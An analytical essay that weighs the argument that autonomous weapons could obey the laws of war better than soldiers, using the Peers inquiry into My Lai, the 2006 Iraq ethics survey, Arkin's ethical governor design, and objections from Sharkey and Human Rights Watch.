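# My Lai and wartime atrocities in the argument that autonomous weapons could outperform soldiers

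## What happened at My Lai, and what is known about why soldiers commit atrocities

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and a desire for revenge, and that machines, which lack these emotions, could obey the laws of war better. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the fullest version of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Others point to My Lai, the Vietnamese hamlet where American soldiers killed several hundred villagers on 16 March 1968, as a crime that machines would not have committed.

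An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell fighters from civilians and may attack only fighters and military objects. Under the rule of proportionality, the civilian harm they expect to cause must not be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. Proportionality concerns harm that attackers foresee but do not intend, so it does not apply to soldiers who line up villagers and shoot them. Rules of engagement are separate from these laws and are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given operation.

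"Atrocity" here means the deliberate killing or grave abuse of noncombatants, not accidental or incidental harm. Noncombatants are people soldiers may not attack, such as civilians, prisoners and wounded fighters who can no longer fight.

### The company and its orders

Most of the detail about My Lai comes from an Army inquiry led by Lieutenant General William Peers, which reported in March 1970. The Army kept the report secret for more than four years. *The My Lai Massacre and Its Cover-up* (Goldstein, Marshall and Schwartz, 1976) later reprinted its main volume. Although Peers's task was to find out why the Army's first investigations had failed, his report also describes the killing in great detail. It discusses the causes more briefly, and Peers did not offer that discussion as a complete explanation.

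The killers at My Lai came from C Company, roughly a hundred infantrymen under Captain Ernest Medina. The company had reached Vietnam in December 1967 and was temporarily part of Task Force Barker, an improvised battalion that Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker ran with a very small staff. The company had never fought an identifiable enemy at close range. During two operations in February around Son My, the village that included My Lai, mines and booby traps killed or wounded 15 of its men. Booby traps killed or wounded five more on 14 March. Villagers had not warned the company about the mines, and several soldiers felt that friendly people would have.

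On 15 March Barker planned an attack on a battalion of the Viet Cong, South Vietnam's communist guerrillas, that he believed was in Son My. His staff told the company commanders that most of the population were Viet Cong or sympathisers and that the civilians would leave for market by 7 a.m. Barker ordered the commanders to burn the houses, kill the livestock and destroy the food. Nobody gave instructions about villagers who might have stayed at home.

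Medina then briefed his own men. He told them to expect an enemy that outnumbered them two to one and reminded them of their losses, and many of them testified that he presented the attack as a chance to get even. Witnesses disagreed about what he said about the inhabitants. "We knew we were supposed to kill everyone in the village," one rifleman testified. Another recalled that Medina had not said so, but that the men took it that way when they talked afterwards. The inquiry found no specific order to kill noncombatants in any of the briefings. But the men were told that only the enemy would be in My Lai and that they were to destroy the enemy.

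### The morning of 16 March

Artillery hit the landing zone and the south-western part of My Lai at about 7.24. The rules of engagement allowed this because a commander could shell an inhabited village without warning if he judged that a warning would jeopardise a ground operation. The first helicopters landed at 7.30 and nobody shot at them. A pilot in the second wave reported fire from a nearby hamlet, so the task force logged the landing zone as "hot", although no bullet had struck a helicopter or a passenger. C Company met no resistance all day, and its only casualty was a man who shot himself in the foot with a pistol.

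Two platoons entered the hamlet at about 7.50. In the southern half, the men of Lieutenant William Calley's 1st Platoon shot people as they fled, threw grenades into houses and shelters, and rounded up many of those still alive. In the northern half, the 2nd Platoon, under Lieutenant Stephen Brooks, took no prisoners. Its men called families out of their shelters and shot most of them as they emerged. By about 8.30 the company had reported 84 enemy dead.

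Between 8.45 and 9.00, men of the 1st Platoon shot 20 to 50 villagers they had been guarding south of the hamlet. Some minutes later, on Calley's order, they shot another 70 to 80 in an irrigation ditch to the east. Calley fired as well. The 2nd Platoon had meanwhile moved on to Binh Tay, a cluster of houses 400 metres to the north. Its men raped women there. They also made a group of women and children squat in a circle and fired a grenade launcher into them.

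Sometime between 9.15 and 9.30, Medina radioed Brooks to stop the killing. The 2nd Platoon stopped, gathered the 50 or 60 people still alive in Binh Tay, and sent them away without further harm. In My Lai itself, the killing went on for about another hour, until a further order to stop. During that hour, members of the 3rd Platoon, which had followed to burn the houses, killed a group of 7 to 12 women and children, and soldiers from Medina's own headquarters group killed wounded villagers and a crying child.

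The two standard counts of the dead are the Vietnamese government's list of 504 names and the US Army criminal investigators' figure of 347. Much of the difference arises because the Army's figure covers a smaller area. It is based on a census of My Lai before and after the attack, and it excludes people who had come in from other hamlets, as well as the dead at Binh Tay and at My Khe, near the coast, where another unit, B Company, may have killed as many as 90 people the same morning. Peers counted only killings that American witnesses could corroborate and reached a minimum of 175 to 200 for C Company. He could confirm three or four of those dead as Viet Cong.

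### The men who refused, and Thompson's crew

Some soldiers would not fire. Robert Maples, a machine-gunner in Calley's platoon, and the rifleman James Dursi refused Calley's order to shoot the people in the ditch. Others avoided taking part in the killing without confronting anyone. None of these men reported the crimes to higher headquarters at the time.

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson made the one determined attempt to intervene. He was flying a small scout helicopter over the hamlet with his crew chief, Glenn Andreotta, and his door gunner, Lawrence Colburn. Thompson marked wounded villagers with smoke and radioed for soldiers to treat them. Then he saw that some of the people in the ditch were moving, and landed to ask for help. A sergeant replied that the only way to help them was to kill them, which Thompson took for a joke. As the helicopter left, Andreotta saw a sergeant shooting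 into the ditch.

Thompson could radio only one of his two escort gunships. Its crew relayed his messages to the other gunship, whose crew relayed them to the task force. Somewhere along this chain, a second request for help with the wounded became a report of eight or nine enemy bodies with military equipment. Medina went to collect the equipment and, as he later admitted, shot a woman he found there.

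Thompson next saw American soldiers approaching a bunker with villagers inside. He landed, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they fired on the villagers, and walked to the bunker. Between 12 and 16 people came out. At his request, one of the gunship pilots landed and flew them to safety in two or three trips. Thompson's crew then returned to the ditch, found a small boy alive among the bodies and took him to hospital.

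### Concealment and trial

Around noon, Thompson reported what he had seen, and other aircrew backed him up. Barker told Thompson's commander that he could find nothing to support the story. Medina admitted to 20 to 28 civilian deaths and blamed them on artillery and helicopters. When the brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, ordered C Company back to count the bodies, the division commander, Major General Samuel Koster, cancelled the order. In his own investigation, Henderson mainly talked with Thompson and a few others and asked some soldiers, as a group, whether they had witnessed any atrocities. In April a Vietnamese district chief passed on an allegation that Americans had killed more than 400 people in one hamlet. Henderson dismissed such claims as propaganda and wrote that artillery and crossfire had killed 20 civilians.

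The task force reported 128 enemy dead on the first day but only three captured weapons, which should have been enough to show that its story was false. An Army photographer, Ronald Haeberle, had also photographed the victims, some of them moments before they died. He kept the photographs from his superiors, and the Army reporter who accompanied him wrote a false account of the operation.

The story came out because Ronald Ridenhour, a veteran who had not been at My Lai, gathered accounts from soldiers who had. In March 1969 he described them in letters to the Secretary of Defense and other officials in Washington. The journalist Seymour Hersh published the first newspaper story that November, and Haeberle's photographs appeared a week later.

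The Army charged 14 officers over the cover-up and convicted none of them. A court-martial acquitted Medina of all charges. Another convicted Calley in March 1971 of murdering 22 villagers and sentenced him to life in prison, which the Army reduced to 20 years and then to 10. He served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest. Goldstein and colleagues noted that Calley was the only one of the 30 suspects on Peers's list whom the military justice system held to account. The appeal courts rejected his defence that he was following orders, holding that a soldier must disobey an order that a person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful.

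### What the inquiry blamed

The Peers report has a chapter on the factors that contributed to the massacre, none of which Peers thought sufficient by itself. They fall into four groups: emotion, orders and false information, training, and command.

The evidence that emotion contributed to the massacre is strong, and it is what supporters of autonomous weapons have in mind. Many soldiers testified to grief, frustration and a desire for revenge. Peers concluded that the mines and booby traps had contributed significantly to what happened. He also thought some men's general hostility to the Vietnamese had played a part, though he noted that others in the company were fond of them. Medina had also encouraged the men's anger the day before, to prepare them for a hard fight.

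Peers concluded in his formal findings that the massacre "resulted primarily from the nature of the orders" that officers in the task force had issued, together with an intelligence estimate that grew more misleading at each level it passed through. Events at Binh Tay support him. Soldiers there stopped on a radio call and let 50 people walk away, which men in an uncontrollable rage would hardly have done. But while false information might explain the first shots at running figures, it cannot explain why soldiers shot babies an hour later, when they could see whom they had caught. The briefings don't explain the rapes either, since no officer had mentioned rape in them.

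The brigade had left for Vietnam early after a shortened training programme and had taken in many replacements. Peers judged its instruction on the Geneva Conventions, noncombatants and the rules of engagement to be marginal at best. The written rules on the treatment of civilians and prisoners were sound. Under a directive in force at the time, American troops were not to treat people as Viet Cong merely because they lived in territory that the Viet Cong controlled, and soldiers were supposed to carry cards on the humane treatment of prisoners. However, the rules on reporting war crimes had a gap. A soldier was to report them to his commanding officer, but nobody had made clear what he should do if that officer had taken part.

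The failures of command began well before March. Members of C Company had gone unpunished after beating and raping Vietnamese civilians, and possibly murdering some, on earlier operations. On the day of the massacre, no commander above Medina landed in Son My to see what was happening, though several flew over it. Peers believed that if a single leader had raised the question of noncombatants on 15 March, this might have averted or greatly limited the massacre.

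My Khe offers a rough check on these explanations, because B Company differed from C Company in some relevant ways. Its captain did not tolerate mistreatment of civilians, and Peers found no sign that he had called for revenge. He had, however, repeated the claim that everyone in the area was Viet Cong or a sympathiser. That morning booby traps killed one of the company's officers and wounded seven men. The platoon that went on to My Khe knew of these losses, and the dead officer had once led it. Like C Company, these men had fresh grief and a false picture of the inhabitants, but without a call for revenge. It is impossible to say which mattered more, the grief or the false picture, because each of the ten or so men who did the shooting had died, refused to testify or said that he remembered nothing.

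### Prisoners in Iraq

Unclear rules and failed supervision, which contributed to My Lai, also contributed to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq. Combat fear explains less of this abuse, because the victims were already in custody. The U.S. Army's report on Iraqi prison torture concluded that no policy or order had caused the violent and sexual abuse, and that the soldiers responsible knew they were breaking approved procedures. It attributed some of the lesser abuse to confusion about which interrogation methods were permitted. But in Human Rights Watch's *No Blood, No Foul*, soldiers who served elsewhere in Iraq described beatings, stress positions and sleep deprivation as authorised and routine. One interrogator said that when he and his colleagues complained to a colonel, two military lawyers gave them a slide show on why the treatment was legal.

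### The 2006 survey of troops in Iraq

Inquiries into single crimes cannot show how common misconduct is or how closely it is associated with anger. The most useful figures on both come from a 2006 survey in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, reported in *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). About 1,300 soldiers and nearly 450 Marines completed anonymous questionnaires. Earlier surveys in the series had covered mental health, and this was the first to include questions on battlefield ethics. Arkin cites the results to support his case.

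About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, for example by hitting or kicking them, or had damaged property unnecessarily. About a third said they had insulted or cursed at civilians. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, reported that fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and of the Marines (38%) agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. About 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a member of their own unit for unethical conduct.

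The troops were reporting their own conduct, and some will have kept quiet about what they did, even on an anonymous form, so the true rate may well be higher. But the 10% also includes troops who damaged property without good reason and never touched anyone. The figure doesn't measure massacres either. Kicking a civilian at a checkpoint is wrong, but it is far less serious than the killings at My Lai and may have different causes.

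The survey team also found that troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels. Suppose, for illustration, that half the troops are angry and that the overall rate is 10%. The rate would then be about 13.3% among the angry troops and 6.7% among the calmer ones. If anger alone caused the difference, removing it would bring everyone down to 6.7% and cut mistreatment by a third. If only a quarter of the troops were angry, the cut would be a fifth.

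On these assumptions, a third is the most one could hope for, because the doubling is a correlation. Heavy combat was associated with a similar increase in mistreatment, and it can both anger soldiers and put them in front of more civilians under worse conditions. Some of the anger may also have followed the mistreatment. In response, Major General Gale Pollock announced in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that courses for junior leaders would give more attention to battlefield ethics. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) gave Congress further strategies for improving that training.

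The evidence for Vietnam is weaker. In a 1975 study, Strayer and Ellenhorn asked returning veterans about atrocities, but they counted men who had witnessed one together with men who had committed one. Their method would put Thompson and Calley in the same category, so the result indicates how many veterans had been near an atrocity but not what share took part.

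## Arkin's argument and the software meant to carry it out

Arkin reads the 2006 survey as evidence of something general. In his view, it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to keep to the laws of war under the strain of battle, even after training. He did the research behind his 2009 book at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article he drew mainly from the book and published in 2010, contains most of the argument. An article of 2013 supplies the claim about duty. In outline:

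1. Soldiers often break the laws of war.
2. The causes lie largely in human psychology, especially fear, anger, frustration and the desire for revenge.
3. Engineers can build machines without these traits.
4. Such machines could therefore obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
5. If so, there may be a moral duty to use them, because they would save noncombatants.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use autonomous weapons if they turn out to obey the law better than people do. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's position on using precision-guided weapons in cities.

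The claim about psychology is weaker than it looks, because only some of the eleven explanations for war crimes that Arkin lists are states of mind, such as a desire for revenge after heavy losses or pleasure in killing. Others are problems with how an army is run, including high turnover among commanders, poor training, unclear orders, and pressure for a high body count. A machine would not act out of anger, but people would still write its orders, so some of these problems could remain.

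### Why a machine might do better

Arkin's first reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, and its commander can accept losing it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan added in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that self-defence would therefore not excuse a robot's killing of civilians.

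Engineers can also leave anger and frustration out of autonomous weapons, and may be able to avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect and ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. He cites research that attributes the error partly to scenario fulfilment.

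His other reasons are technical. Robots could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and could combine information from many sources faster than a person can.

Most of these reasons concern mistakes, such as that of the Vincennes crew, who believed they were firing at a warplane. Better sensors and more patience might prevent such errors, which kill many civilians, but atrocities are deliberate. For atrocities, Arkin's case rests mainly on autonomous weapons' lack of anger and hatred. Self-preservation explains little of what happened at My Lai, where C Company met no resistance.

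A machine can also lack bad motives and still break the law. A landmine feels no anger, but it cannot tell a soldier from a child. To get from the third claim to the fourth, Arkin needs a machine that can recognise whom it may attack, and his argument about emotion doesn't show that one can be built.

### Arkin's limits, and his use of My Lai

In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a set of slides for a defence industry audience, Arkin (2014) limited robots to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. He wanted them used in wars between states, not in counterinsurgency, and in places where they would meet few civilians. They would work alongside soldiers rather than replace them. Arkin (2013) warned that the technology would not come soon or easily, and supported a moratorium until the machines met international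 standards. He was "not averse" to a ban, but thought calls for one were premature and a ban was probably unenforceable. He also wrote that he did not advocate using robots as weapons of war but saw their use as largely inevitable.

My Lai falls outside these limits. It was a counterinsurgency operation in an inhabited village, and nobody had warned the inhabitants.

Arkin's standard, that robots should do better than soldiers, is also lower than many people want. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), his final report to the Army, includes an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. About two-thirds of respondents thought that robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and more than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was an American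 or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the sample does not represent the public, but it was probably biased in favour of robots.

Arkin's 2010 article mentions My Lai once, to show how atrocities affect public opinion and, through it, troop morale. He calls these effects "secondary reasons" for preventing such events. He doesn't argue in that passage that a robot would have behaved differently.

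In his slides, Arkin comes closer to claiming that machines would have prevented My Lai. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, a talk from April 2007, showed My Lai with Abu Ghraib and Haditha, an Iraqi town where US Marines killed civilians in 2005, under the question "How can we avoid this?" The same slide included the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University. In 2014 Arkin reused the question and also asked what robotics could offer to make such situations less likely. He was expressing a hope about atrocities in general, which is still weaker than that claim.

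### Other writers' stronger claims

The Washington Post's *Robots could eventually replace soldiers in warfare. Is that a good thing?* (2016) makes the stronger claim that My Lai would not have happened if robots could enforce basic rules such as "don't shoot women and children". People quote this line in favour of autonomous weapons, but the article ends by calling for an international ban on them. Although it accepts that machines may apply simple rules better than soldiers have, it objects that a machine can only mimic a moral decision.

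The concession assumes that robots could recognise women and children, and that someone would load the rule and leave it switched on. The rule also doesn't quite match the laws of war. They protect old men and unarmed young men too, both of whom were among the dead at My Lai, and they make a woman who is fighting a lawful target.

Hot Air's *Robot weapons* (2015), a repost of an opinion piece, made the argument about emotion without mentioning My Lai. It argued that a machine will not grow scared, hate anyone or try to save its own life. It also compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars, which may prevent deaths that human drivers now cause through poor decisions. The comparison suits accidents better than massacres, because drivers rarely mean to hit anyone.

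The US government has defended the technology on different grounds. In April 2018 it submitted a working paper to the governments that discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

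- Munitions could destroy or disable themselves when they no longer serve a military purpose.
- Software could search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians and hospitals.
- Better models could predict the damage from a strike.
- Automated targeting could make weapons more accurate, so that armies need fewer or smaller warheads.
- Robots could scout ahead, so that soldiers under surprise attack less often have to shoot back at once.

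Much of the evidence is about precision. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper urged governments to encourage such technology instead of banning or stigmatising it.

The argument from precision does not depend on soldiers being angry or cruel, and it is stronger than Arkin's in one respect, because anyone can examine the record of guided bombs. But in many of its examples, a person has already chosen the weapon's target. Precision would also have saved nobody at My Lai, because the soldiers at the ditch hit the people they were aiming at.

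### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's answer to deliberate wrongdoing is the ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks those that break them. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe speeds. According to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of the book, Arkin starts from two conditions: the rules of engagement must oblige the robot to attack, and the attack must not conflict with any law of war. His team turned these into a procedure:

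1. **Proposed action.** The robot's control software proposes an attack.
2. **Evidence.** The perception system labels the target, for example as a fighter or a noncombatant, and gives a degree of certainty. The governor combines this with mission data and outside intelligence and produces simple statements, such as "the target is near a hospital".
3. **Certainty threshold.** If the certainty is below a level that planners set before the mission, the robot may not attack. It can manoeuvre for a better look.
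4. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks the rules that forbid attacks, such as those protecting hospitals, cultural property and people who have surrendered. A single violation blocks the attack.
5. **Obligations.** At least one of the mission's rules must positively require the attack. It is not enough that nothing forbids it.
6. **Least harmful strike.** The governor compares weapons and release positions, discards any that would break a prohibition, and looks for the one with the least expected harm to civilians and buildings. The harm it will accept rises with the military importance of the target. If every option exceeds the limit, it blocks the attack.

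The coded laws of war stay in the system between missions, and changing them takes permission from two people. The rules of engagement change with each mission. So a commander cannot easily delete the ban on attacking hospitals, but he decides where the robot may fire and what it must destroy.

The design also includes an operator override, which reverses the governor's decision. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but forcing an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge each rule that the attack would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities.

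Arkin and colleagues recognised that letting operators override the system's refusal to fire could lead to atrocities. They wrote that it might be wise to omit this power, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". Arkin nevertheless recommended overrides both to fire and to hold fire in his 2014 slides. Requiring two people to approve an override helps only if one of them objects, and if Calley's platoon had operated such a robot, the two would have been Calley and Medina, who had briefed the men the day before the massacre.

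### What the simulation showed

Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. For the demonstration, they made the drone's control software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

The team based one scenario on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as protected cultural property and blocked the attack.

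In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both, though a strike from there might have killed the people in the taxi. The governor permitted the strike because the mission's limits allowed some civilian harm. The team had made up those limits, along with the figures for each weapon's effects.

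These runs showed that the software could apply a set of rules consistently when it had an accurate description of the scene. The drone had already identified the enemy with confidence, so the runs did not test whether it could do so in a real battle. The team also did not compare the governor with soldiers facing the same decisions, and Arkin's main claim is about that comparison.

### The My Lai briefing as an input

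A robot with an ethical governor sent into My Lai would have received the same false intelligence as C Company, that anyone still in the village would be the enemy. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not one of Arkin's. His team had not settled on a method for combining evidence but expected it to involve probabilities.

The robot sees a villager, and its sensors favour "civilian" over "fighter" by five to one. In other words, a civilian is five times as likely as a fighter to look and move like this. The robot may fire only if it is at least 90% certain that the villager is a fighter. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior belief with new evidence, multiplies the prior odds of "fighter" by one-fifth:

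odds after the observation = odds before it × 1/5

With a prior belief of 5%, the odds fall from 1:19 to 1:95, a probability of about 1%, and the robot holds its fire. With a prior of 99%, the odds fall from 99:1 to 19.8:1, which is still a probability of about 95%, so the robot fires.

| Belief before looking that the villager is a fighter | Belief after looking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Holds fire |
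| 50% | 17% | Holds fire |
| 90% | 64% | Holds fire |
| 99% | 95% | Fires |

A briefing has this effect only if it sets the prior at about 98% or higher, and the briefing at My Lai was that confident. The true share of fighters was probably nearer the top row, since Peers could confirm three or four Viet Cong among at least 175 dead, or about 2%. If 5% of the villagers were fighters and a hundred villagers looked like the one in the example, the robot with the false briefing would fire on all hundred, and about 99 would be civilians.

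This robot kills because it started from a false assumption. It has no anger, and it gives the contrary evidence its full weight, so scenario fulfilment isn't the cause either. Even if the starting assumption were correct, planners could do similar damage by lowering the firing threshold.

The example also shows where a machine might have done better. A second, independent observation of the same strength would lower the probability to about 80%, and the robot would hold fire. However, Arkin's design provides for a closer look when certainty is below the threshold, and here the first look leaves it above. Even with a prior of 99%, a single observation would stop the attack if it favoured "civilian" by more than 11 to 1, and a clear view of a baby should favour it by far more than that. The rule against killing captives would also have protected the people whom Calley's men had rounded up,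 provided that the robot could recognise them as captives.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, objects that machines cannot do this reliably. His objection is partly about sensors and the software that interprets their data, and partly about the law, which gives a programmer no usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians negatively, as people who are not members of armed forces, and they lose their protection while they take a direct part in fighting. To apply these rules in a village, a soldier has to work out what people are doing and why. Human Rights Watch (2018) also questioned, in the treaty talks, whether the technology could comply with distinction or proportionality.

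Arkin concedes much of this. His team called accurate target identification a major assumption of their research, and his 2014 slides still listed it as an open problem, along with recognising that an enemy has surrendered or been wounded. He sees no fundamental scientific barrier to solving these problems, so his disagreement with Sharkey is about whether later machines will manage what the early ones could not.

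Image recognition has improved greatly since 2009, and software can now pick out people, vehicles and weapons in video. By 2025 both sides in Ukraine were using drones that could lock on to a target and finish the attack after jamming had cut the radio link. But an operator had usually chosen the target, so these attacks are evidence of how well software can track a target, not of how well it can tell civilians from fighters. A proper test of Arkin's claim would measure how often a machine in the field mistakes civilians for fighters, including when the fighters dress as civilians, and compare that with how often soldiers make the same mistake in the same conditions.

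Civilians were easier to identify at My Lai than in most cases. Any sensor might have had difficulty when the first shots were fired, but the villagers whom soldiers later held under guard were plainly civilians. Sharkey's objection therefore applies most to a machine's first shots, and much less to the claim that it would have spared the people at the ditch.

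## Whether removing emotion also removes mercy and refusal

Many critics would reject Arkin's argument even if a weapon could reliably tell villagers from fighters. Anger leads some soldiers to kill people they should not, but compassion leads others to hold their fire, and a machine has neither. The critics have two kinds of restraint in mind. A soldier shows mercy when he spares someone he may lawfully kill, such as an enemy who hasn't noticed him. He refuses when he disobeys an order to kill someone the law protects. My Lai tested whether soldiers would refuse, because the villagers were noncombatants and the law forbade killing them.

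### Compassion as a safeguard

When announcing its November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that autonomous weapons would lack human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". The report illustrates the argument with a child who points a gun. Shooting the child might be lawful, and a robot might do it, but a soldier might think of his own children, hold fire, and try to capture the child or take another route.

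Supporters of autonomous weapons can partly answer the example of a soldier who, out of mercy, risks his life by not shooting at a child. A robot that holds fire risks only a machine, so planners could forbid it to shoot at children at all. But they would have to think of the case beforehand, whereas a soldier can show mercy in a situation that nobody foresaw.

In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch granted that the point about fear and anger had "some merit", but replied that other emotions protect people, because human beings are generally reluctant to kill. Most of the research it relied on concerns reluctance to kill enemy fighters. Human Rights Watch considered it "reasonable to assume" that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians, prisoners and the wounded.

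It also warned that even hardened troops may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a leader with autonomous weapons would not have to fear this. The warning holds even if most soldiers are not kind, as long as a leader cannot be sure they will obey.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025), Human Rights Watch restated the argument in terms of human rights law and applied it to policing, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort. It argued that a machine could not calm a suspect down and might mistake the suspect's fear of it for a threat. It conceded that soldiers and police officers also violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replied that people can uphold rights too, and called many of its concerns about machines "intrinsic and immutable". That may be true of its objection that a machine cannot value a human life, but it wrote only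 that it "seems unlikely" that machines could learn to read people's behaviour as well as a person does.

### What "humane" means

Arkin has said he aims to build robots that might act more humanely than people do under stress. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey objected to the word "humanely" because being humane means showing kindness, mercy and sympathy, which software lacks. He thought Arkin's rules could be worth having as safety constraints that reduce civilian deaths, but that describing them in human terms creates false expectations. He also suspected that military publicists might use talk of a robot with a conscience to quiet opposition while civilians kept dying.

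Part of this dispute is only about wording. If "more humane" is replaced with "kills fewer noncombatants", Arkin can still make his main claim, and people can test it. The same applies to his later work on what he calls moral emotions. In 2009 he and Patrick Ulam described an "ethical adaptor", software that raises a value called guilt when a robot's strike does more harm than predicted, and progressively disables the robot's weapons as that value rises. The robot feels no remorse, but software that disarms it after unexpected harm could be useful whatever the value is called, though it acts only after the harm has happened.

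Sharkey's other objection would hold even if different terms were used. He argued that following rules is not enough for ethical conduct, because real situations require people to interpret the rules. He quoted Major Daniel Davis, an American veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, who wrote that a machine cannot notice that something has gone wrong and act on it without orders.

### The evidence for a reluctance to kill

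Much of the evidence that people naturally resist killing goes back to Brigadier General S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian who interviewed soldiers after battles in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 20% of riflemen had fired their weapons. Arkin and Sharkey both cite the figure. Dave Grossman, a retired Army officer, built on it in *On Killing* (1995), and Human Rights Watch quotes Grossman on the "intense resistance" to killing.

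The historian Roger Spiller undermined Marshall's figure in a 1988 article, *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. An assistant who had usually attended Marshall's interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. Marshall's surviving notebooks contained none of the calculations needed to produce the figure, and his letters contained no sign that he was collecting statistics. Spiller concluded that Marshall appeared to have invented the systematic data behind it. Robert Engen later examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the Second World War. The officers did not describe a general failure to fire, and some complained that their men fired too much.

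Sharkey acknowledged "very sharp criticisms" of Marshall's methods but thought other battles supported the general finding. Most of his examples come from the historian Richard Holmes and from Grossman:

- At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans crossing open fields and hit 404 of them.
- British soldiers surrounded by Zulu warriors fired at point-blank range and scored one hit for every 13 rounds.
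- In Vietnam, American troops fired an estimated 50,000 bullets or more for each enemy killed.
- About 90% of the 27,574 muskets recovered after the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863 were still loaded, one of them with 23 charges.

All of these have other explanations. Troops in Vietnam often fired without a visible target to keep the enemy's heads down. Soldiers at Gettysburg who fell before they could fire would have dropped loaded muskets, and the man who loaded his 23 times may have been too frightened to notice that it wasn't firing. Fear also spoils aim. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, cites an experiment in which high anxiety cut the accuracy of experienced infantrymen by 20 to 40%. That effect alone is too small to account for Wissembourg, but range, smoke and haste would have reduced accuracy further.

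Accounts of individual soldiers who explained why they held fire are better evidence. In a case Heller takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 saw a German wandering in the open, enjoying the spring weather. They debated whether to shoot him and decided to scare him away. *Battlefield Mercy*, an article about soldiers who spare lawful targets, identifies the usual motives as empathy, self-reflection and the target's vulnerability. Such cases show that mercy happens, but not how often. Mercy can also endanger the soldiers who show it. The sergeant at Anzio said his men should have killed the German, who would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

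Heller cites a figure that 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy, and infers that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. The figure doesn't establish this, because soldiers can fire without killing anyone. But Grossman uses similar figures to argue that modern training overcomes the reluctance to kill, and if he is right, civilians cannot rely on that reluctance for protection. At My Lai, soldiers shot women and infants at close range, with no enemy fire to frighten them.

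*Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?*, a 2017 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, defended soldiers by pointing out that about 90% of troops in the 2006 Iraq survey had not reported mistreating noncombatants or damaging property needlessly. This is a fair reminder that most troops behave decently even in a brutal war. However, the post wrongly stated that 53% agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, when that is the share of soldiers who did not agree.

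### Thompson's crew as a test

Thompson's crew directly saved 13 to 17 people, counting the villagers in the bunker and the boy from the ditch. By the two standard death tolls, that is one person saved for every 20 to 40 killed. Nobody else intervened as determinedly, although C Company had about a hundred men on the ground and other aircrews were overhead. Maples and Dursi refused to shoot at the ditch, but other men killed the villagers there.

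Critics of autonomous weapons can point out that a robot of Arkin's design would not have done what Thompson did. Nobody had ordered him to land, and no rule told him to have his crew aim at American soldiers. He sensed that something was wrong and acted without orders, which Davis thought a machine could not do. The ethical governor can only block attacks by its own robot, not attacks by others.

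Supporters can reply that nobody would have needed rescuing from robots that recognised captives and would not shoot them, and that compassion failed in nearly everyone else. Thompson also served in a different unit from the infantry and had not heard Medina's briefing, so his conduct may owe as much to his distance from the company as to human nature.

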